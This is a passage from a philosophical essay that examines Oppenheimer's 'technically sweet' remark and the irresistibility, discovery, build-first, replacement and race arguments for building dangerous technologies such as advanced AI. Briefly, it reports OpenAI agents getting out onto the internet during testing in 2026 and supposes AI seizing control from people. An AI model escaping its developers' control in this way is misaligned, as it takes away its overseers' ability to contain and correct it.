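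That separation is harder to make in AI. A mirror protein cannot reproduce, so a biologist can study it without accidentally creating a mirror bacterium. AI companies sell general ability, and the ability that lets a model finish a week of programming could also let it break into computers. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on what a model can do, but companies keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Governments would also have to check one another's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief on verification calls for trusted and confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI, since countries will not want to reveal their models.

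The cases also differ in how much a single breach matters. He Jiankui's violation was serious for three children, but it did not make embryo editing a common practice. A single release of mirror bacteria could be irreversible, so restraint has to be nearly perfect. With AI, the damage from a breach depends on what the first company to break an agreement could do with its lead. If it gained only a better product, the others could punish it and carry on. If its system could rapidly improve itself or take control from people, a single violation might defeat the purpose of the agreement.

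## Whether the remark can justify anything

The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria showed that people can turn down a technically sweet project. Oppenheimer told the board what scientists do, but he did not say whether they ought to turn such projects down. Several writers have nevertheless read his description as a rule, usually to attack it.

### From a description to a rule

In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a history of the atomic scientists first published in German in 1956, the journalist Robert Jungk used the remark to explain why scientists who had opposed the Super in 1949 welcomed the Teller–Ulam design at Princeton in June 1951. Gordon Dean of the AEC recalled that everyone at the table, including Oppenheimer, left full of enthusiasm. Jungk called this enthusiasm macabre and wrote that modern scientists, whom he compared to Faust, find whatever is technically sweet irresistible.

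"Irresistible" is stronger than anything Oppenheimer said. He told the board that people go ahead, which doesn't mean they can't stop. Bethe, who had been at the Princeton meeting, objected when he reviewed the American edition of Jungk's book in 1958. He allowed that Jungk might be right about some scientists, but said the main argument at the meeting was that the bomb had become unavoidable, because the government would certainly finish it and the Russians could probably make one too.

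Jungk also contrasted the Americans unfavorably with the German physicists, who he thought had held back from giving Hitler a bomb. Historians who later studied the German records found that those physicists had worked willingly and were fascinated by the research. If both groups were fascinated, fascination does not explain why only the Americans produced a bomb.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation, stated the rule most briefly, in the subtitle of *The triumph of technology* (1967): "can" implies "ought". This reverses an older principle of moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan thought that planners had begun to treat whatever engineers could do as something society must do. In a book chapter with the same title, he proposes that planners first establish what they value and then assess what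 is feasible in that light, the opposite of the order Oppenheimer had described.

In *The Craftsman*, a study of skilled work, the sociologist Sennett (2008) mistakenly calls the remark a diary note with which Oppenheimer "reassured himself". The mistake matters because a private note of reassurance would be an excuse, whereas Oppenheimer was testifying about a committee's advice. Sennett compares Oppenheimer to Pandora, who opened a casket of evils in Greek myth, and argues that curiosity leads people to invent "the fiction that opening the casket is a neutral act".

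Alan Jacobs, an American literary critic, coined the name "Oppenheimer Principle" in a 2015 essay on the reconstruction of human bodies. He used it for the ruling idea of a society that prefers empowerment to restraint and changes things "because we can". He said that people who welcome such power always imagine themselves as the controllers, never as the controlled. In 2023 he applied the idea to AI in *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited*. Altman had said that the way to get AI right was to explore and study the systems and learn to make them safe. Jacobs replied that Altman could not even imagine that getting it right might mean not doing it.

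These writers were criticising the rule, and Oppenheimer had not defended it. Anyone who wants to defend going ahead has to add premises that he left out. Five arguments add such premises, and speakers often shift from one to another.

### Irresistibility

The most forgiving argument treats sweetness as a force that overpowers people:

1. Scientists who see a technically sweet design cannot help building it.
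2. Nobody is to blame for what they cannot help.
3. So scientists are not to blame for building technically sweet things.

Even if scientists could not help pursuing technically sweet work, that would only excuse them for building something, not show that building it was right. But they can help it, as Paul Berg and Kate Adamala showed when they stopped projects of their own. One way to tell a temptation from a compulsion is to ask whether the person would resist it for a good enough reason. A physicist who would turn down a beautiful project because the salary was too low, or drop it to avoid prison, is not under a compulsion.

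In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) describes feeling the temptation and resisting it. Nielsen, a scientist, worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book on neural networks. He began to doubt the wisdom of the work despite "the enormous creative opportunity" in it. He found the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching", because curiosity and the drive to create are central to who he is. He considered changing careers, campaigning against AI and taking his book offline, but decided that it would be hasty to do so before thinking harder about the danger. Despite the attraction, he questioned the work before anybody had built the machines that worried him.

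Even if some people really are unable to stop once they have seen a sweet design, they may still be to blame for what they did earlier. A driver who knows that he falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car while he sleeps, but he chose to set out. A developer who can quote Oppenheimer likewise knows about the temptation in advance, and could arrange for somebody else to decide or commit himself to a stopping point while he is still calm. The remark therefore becomes a weaker excuse as more people learn of it.

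Jacobs comes close to accepting that AI executives cannot help themselves. He borrows the phrase "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen to describe how training in one skill can blind people to everything else. He thinks a narrow technical education and strong incentives have left the leaders of AI companies unable to think morally, and he calls them "moral idiots". This is too sweeping, since surveys show that researchers in the field disagree about the risks. Taken literally, it would also excuse the people he is attacking.

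But he concludes that others should take these decisions out of the executives' hands, and that follows whether or not the executives are to blame. If builders cannot stop themselves, outsiders have a strong reason to decide whether they may build at all. A company that says it cannot resist building therefore gives up its best argument for regulating itself.

### The worth of discovery

A more ambitious argument makes sweetness a reason for building:

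1. Understanding how things work is good in itself.
2. A technically sweet design gives people some of that understanding.
3. So its sweetness is a reason to build it.
4. That reason is strong enough to outweigh the danger.

The first three steps have some merit. Sennett defends the desire to do a job well for its own sake, which he considers a basic human impulse and finds in programmers and doctors as much as in woodworkers. A scientist's sense of beauty is also useful, because a design that solves several problems with one idea is often easier to check than one full of patches, and people who enjoy their work tend to notice its faults.

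The problem is the fourth step, because a real reason can still be too weak to justify an action. It also matters who takes the risk. A mountaineer may risk her own life to climb a beautiful route, but its beauty does not entitle her to risk starting an avalanche above a village. Doctors likewise may not experiment on people without consent, however much they would learn. The builders of a dangerous technology enjoy its technical sweetness, while most of the people it could kill never agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

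The step from understanding to building is also doubtful. Dean recalled that the physicists who met at Princeton were already enthusiastic when the new idea was still a theory with drawings on a blackboard. They learned more by building the device, but much of what made the design sweet was available on paper. Someone who valued only the understanding could have stopped there, or at least tried to find out how much more there was to learn from the explosion.

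Understanding is harder to separate from building in AI than it was with the bomb, because researchers find out what a neural network can do mainly by training it. This makes the discovery argument stronger for AI. But training a model often produces an ability without an explanation of it, so someone who cared most about understanding would have good reason to study existing models before making a more capable one.

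Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that what people could do was "no index to what should be done". Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate, and that a technology's danger grows with its power. He therefore doubted that people could find directions of progress that would be automatically safe, and recommended patience and day-to-day judgment. His view offers little support for banning a field, but it also implies that being able to build a technology doesn't settle whether to build it.

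### Build first

Oppenheimer's phrase "only after" suggests an argument about timing:

1. People can argue well about a technology only if they can foresee its effects.
2. Nobody can foresee its effects until it exists.
3. So people should build it first and argue afterwards.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gives the best support for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma in which society could easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, lists what a society has to supply before cars are of much use, including factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Once these are in place, a city that comes to dislike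 cars cannot simply stop using them.

Early arguments about danger are sometimes wrong. Biologists who halted recombinant DNA work in 1974, for example, later learned that the danger was minimal. Nielsen gives three reasons why the problem is worse for an AI much more intelligent than people. Any route to disaster that a human can describe in detail does not need a superhuman mind to discover it. A very convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. And anyone who works out a detailed route has good reason not to publish it. Sceptics who ask for a specific scenario will therefore usually be disappointed, even if the danger is real.

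But building first deals with only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn a technology's effects only once it has become difficult to change. Collingridge concluded instead that people should prefer technologies they can correct easily and avoid depending on one before they understand it. Sennett makes a similar objection. If the public gets its say only after the work is finished, it usually can't reverse what has been done.

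The claim that nobody can foresee the effects is also exaggerated. Winner grants that some consequences can't be foreseen, but says that many so-called unintended ones, such as rising noise in cities, could have been foreseen and limited. He says people let technologies drift because they expect most of the surprises to be pleasant. He calls this "a voluntary determinism", which works for society "as long as we avoid demanding to know the outcomes too early".

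The atomic bomb, Oppenheimer's own example, also counts against the argument. Nielsen points out that Einstein and Szilard approached Roosevelt with detailed claims about which materials would split, how a chain reaction would become an explosion, and what American institutions should do. Nobody was close to building a bomb in 1939. People could discuss whether they wanted a weapon that could destroy a city without foreseeing how the Cold War would turn out. The 1949 committee had a similar discussion about the Super.

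Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who taught Sennett, went further, telling him in 1962 that the public should have discussed the atomic bomb while scientists were making it. She believed the government could have kept the technical details secret. Her view is hard to accept for a wartime project, since Germany would have learned from a public debate that the bomb was possible and that the Americans were building it. It is easier to accept for AI, because companies already announce that they are trying to build AGI.

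Staged testing is a better answer to the lack of evidence. Researchers try a new drug on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers and finally thousands of patients. They can stop after any stage, so they learn about the drug while stopping is still easy. This works only if a failure at one stage does limited harm, someone other than the developer has the power to stop the work, and each stage is a fair guide to the next.

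The Super met none of these conditions well, since only a full test could show whether it worked. Advanced AI meets them only partly. Companies can test a small model before a large one, but the larger model may do things that the smaller one gave no sign of. Building advanced AI may also cause harm in itself. A hydrogen bomb in storage destroys nothing until someone decides to use it, which leaves at least some time to argue after it is built. But an AI agent acts while its developers are still training and testing it, as OpenAI found when its agents got out onto the internet in 2026. Nielsen adds that an advanced system could be a threat either by acting on its own or by obeying a dangerous person.

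A more modest policy is still defensible, in which people learn from the model they have before deciding whether to build a more capable one. They then argue after one success and before the next, with better evidence at each step. The policy requires them to be willing to stop, because otherwise testing is just another step in building.

### Replacement

The replacement argument, which Hinton used after he left Google, makes no claim that the work is good:

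1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it just as well and just as soon.
2. So my refusal would change nothing.
3. An act that changes nothing cannot be wrong.
4. So I do nothing wrong by taking the work.

Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind for *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces it. George has just taken his doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and the strain on the family is hurting his small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a man who has no such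 scruples and will push the research along with greater zeal.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. Williams thought they would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and was surer still that it was not obviously right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises his two objections. The first is that utilitarians make people responsible for too much, including what others do. The second is that they leave no room for integrity, because George would have to drop the convictions that make him who he is whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would have better results.

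One objection to Williams's answer is that if the other man's zeal led to a worse weapon, its victims might feel that George had put his own integrity ahead of their lives. Williams did not think integrity should always come first. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. The cases seem to differ partly because Jim would save lives immediately and with more certainty. Someone joining an AI company to make it safer is usually in George's position, since the good he expects to do is uncertain and some years away.

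George's case also differs from the replacement argument because the older chemist says George would make a difference. He says George's reluctance would lead him to do less harm than his zealous rival. Someone who joins a dangerous project on these grounds has to stay reluctant and work more cautiously than the person he displaced. A researcher who finds the work too sweet to resist is more like the rival than like George.

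Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the claim that "it makes no difference" in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each leaves someone hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the bean any one bandit took, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that a share in a harm counts even when it is too small for any victim to notice. This matters for AI, where thousands of engineers each contribute a little to a model.

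The replacement argument is true only if one person's refusal would make no difference at all, and that is rare. An employer normally hires the best candidate available, so the next one is likely to be a little slower or a little worse, and has to leave some other job. Believing the argument can also help make it true. If a hundred engineers each go to work on something because they are sure the other ninety-nine will, their shared belief is a large part of why it gets built. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a similar point from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that technology may not drive history but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

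### An illustrative calculation

Small differences can matter a lot when the possible harm is very large. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a leading researcher's resignation delays a project by 0.3 months, or about nine days. Suppose also that each month of delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, because other people use the time to make AI safer. Her resignation then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 0.0003 × 8 billion = 2.4 million. This is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them, and the most likely result is still that her resignation saves nobody.

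Hinton thinks his absence would have caused a delay of about nine days. On these numbers, that is significant, since even an hour's delay would be worth about 11,000 expected lives. But a delay in the 1980s may have been worth much less than one today, because hardly anyone then would have used the time to work on safety.

The result can change sign if the delay helps a more reckless developer. Suppose a reckless rival would bring a risk of catastrophe 10 percentage points higher than the researcher's own company would if it built advanced AI first. The effect of her resignation then depends on how much it raises the rival's chance of being first.

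| Increase in the rival's chance of being first | Change in risk from the delay | Change in risk from the rival | Net result of resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.03 points | 0 | 2.4 million expected lives saved |
| 0.3 points | −0.03 points | +0.03 points | No change |
| 1 point | −0.03 points | +0.10 points | 5.6 million expected lives lost |

A shift of only 0.3 points in the rival's chances cancels the whole benefit, and nobody can measure a shift that small. So a particular researcher cannot use the calculation to decide whether to resign. It does show which facts she would have to argue about: how well others would use the delay, how much more dangerous the rival is, and whether her leaving would help the rival. It also counts against treating "someone else will do it" as decisive, because the calculated effect of resigning can be large in either direction.

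### Rivalry

Karp's essay and Oppenheimer's comment about "enemy hands" both rest on a race argument:

1. A rival will build the technology whatever we do.
2. The world would be worse off if the rival had it first, or alone.
3. Building it ourselves would prevent that harm or greatly reduce it.
4. No safer course, such as an agreement or a defence, would do as well.
5. So we should build it.

If all four premises are true, they can justify building something terrible. The case for starting work on the atomic bomb in 1942 was about as strong as such a case can be, because Germany had able physicists and a government that would probably have used the weapon. But none of the premises is about the design, so the argument would be just as strong if the design were not technically sweet.

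The history of the two bombs confirms that technical sweetness and rivalry are independent. The atomic bomb still interested physicists after the German threat had gone, and the Soviet threat drove work on the Super while its design was still bad. According to Jungk, von Neumann agreed at once to work on the Super and provided the computer that did its calculations. He did so because he had feared communists since his boyhood in Budapest, where he lived through their short period in power.

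Sweetness can still be evidence for the first premise, because rivals are more likely to also find a design that is simple and clearly workable. Bethe made this kind of argument in his reply to Jungk. He did not appeal to the design's beauty, and a clumsy design that was just as easy to find would have alarmed him as much.

Jungk answered Bethe in a later edition. He asked whether the Russians had only been imitating the Americans and might have slowed down if the United States had publicly renounced the hydrogen bomb. He also asked whether anyone may surrender to an evil because it is supposedly inevitable, and remarked that a Christian who pleads inevitability is reasoning like his Marxist opponent. The historical suggestion looks weak, because the Soviet Union had its own programme by 1949. The moral question is better. Calling the bomb "unavoidable" presents the American decision as a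 forecast, but Bethe's real reason was that it would be intolerable for the Russians alone to have the weapon, which is a disputable judgment about which outcome is worse.

Even a sound race argument justifies only staying level with a rival or slightly ahead, which is less than the people who use it often suppose. A company with a nine-month lead could spend most of that time on safety. The argument is also weaker if the rival is racing for the same reason. If each side builds only because it expects the other to, neither is bound to build regardless of what the other does, and both might accept an agreement that they could check. They can find out whether such an agreement is possible only by trying to get one, which the United States did not do before it built the hydrogen bomb.

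### The best case for going ahead

There are better arguments for continuing to build advanced AI than any based on Oppenheimer's remark. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might cure, and people whom nobody can identify in advance die each month without those cures. Researchers also learn how to make powerful AI safe partly by studying powerful AI. If only the more cautious developers stop, the less cautious ones will do that research and set the standards. People have also been wrong before about the dangers of new techniques, including one that has since produced many medicines.

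This case weighs benefits against risks, so it can be compared with the calculation above. About 1.5 million people die worldwide in the nine days of that example. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a nine-day delay means about 150,000 more deaths, far fewer than the 2.4 million expected lives it saves. But if a month's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than about 0.006 percentage points, instead of the example's 0.1, the delay does more harm than good. A defender of going ahead can reasonably say that nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

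The defender and the critic then disagree mainly about what people would do with extra time. An extra month may be very useful if companies test their safeguards and governments negotiate, but it is almost useless if everyone waits and then carries on as before. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a serious mistake. Biologists could learn from experience that recombinant DNA was safe because an error would probably have harmed a limited number of people. Learning from experience is a much worse plan if the first serious error might leave no chance to correct it.
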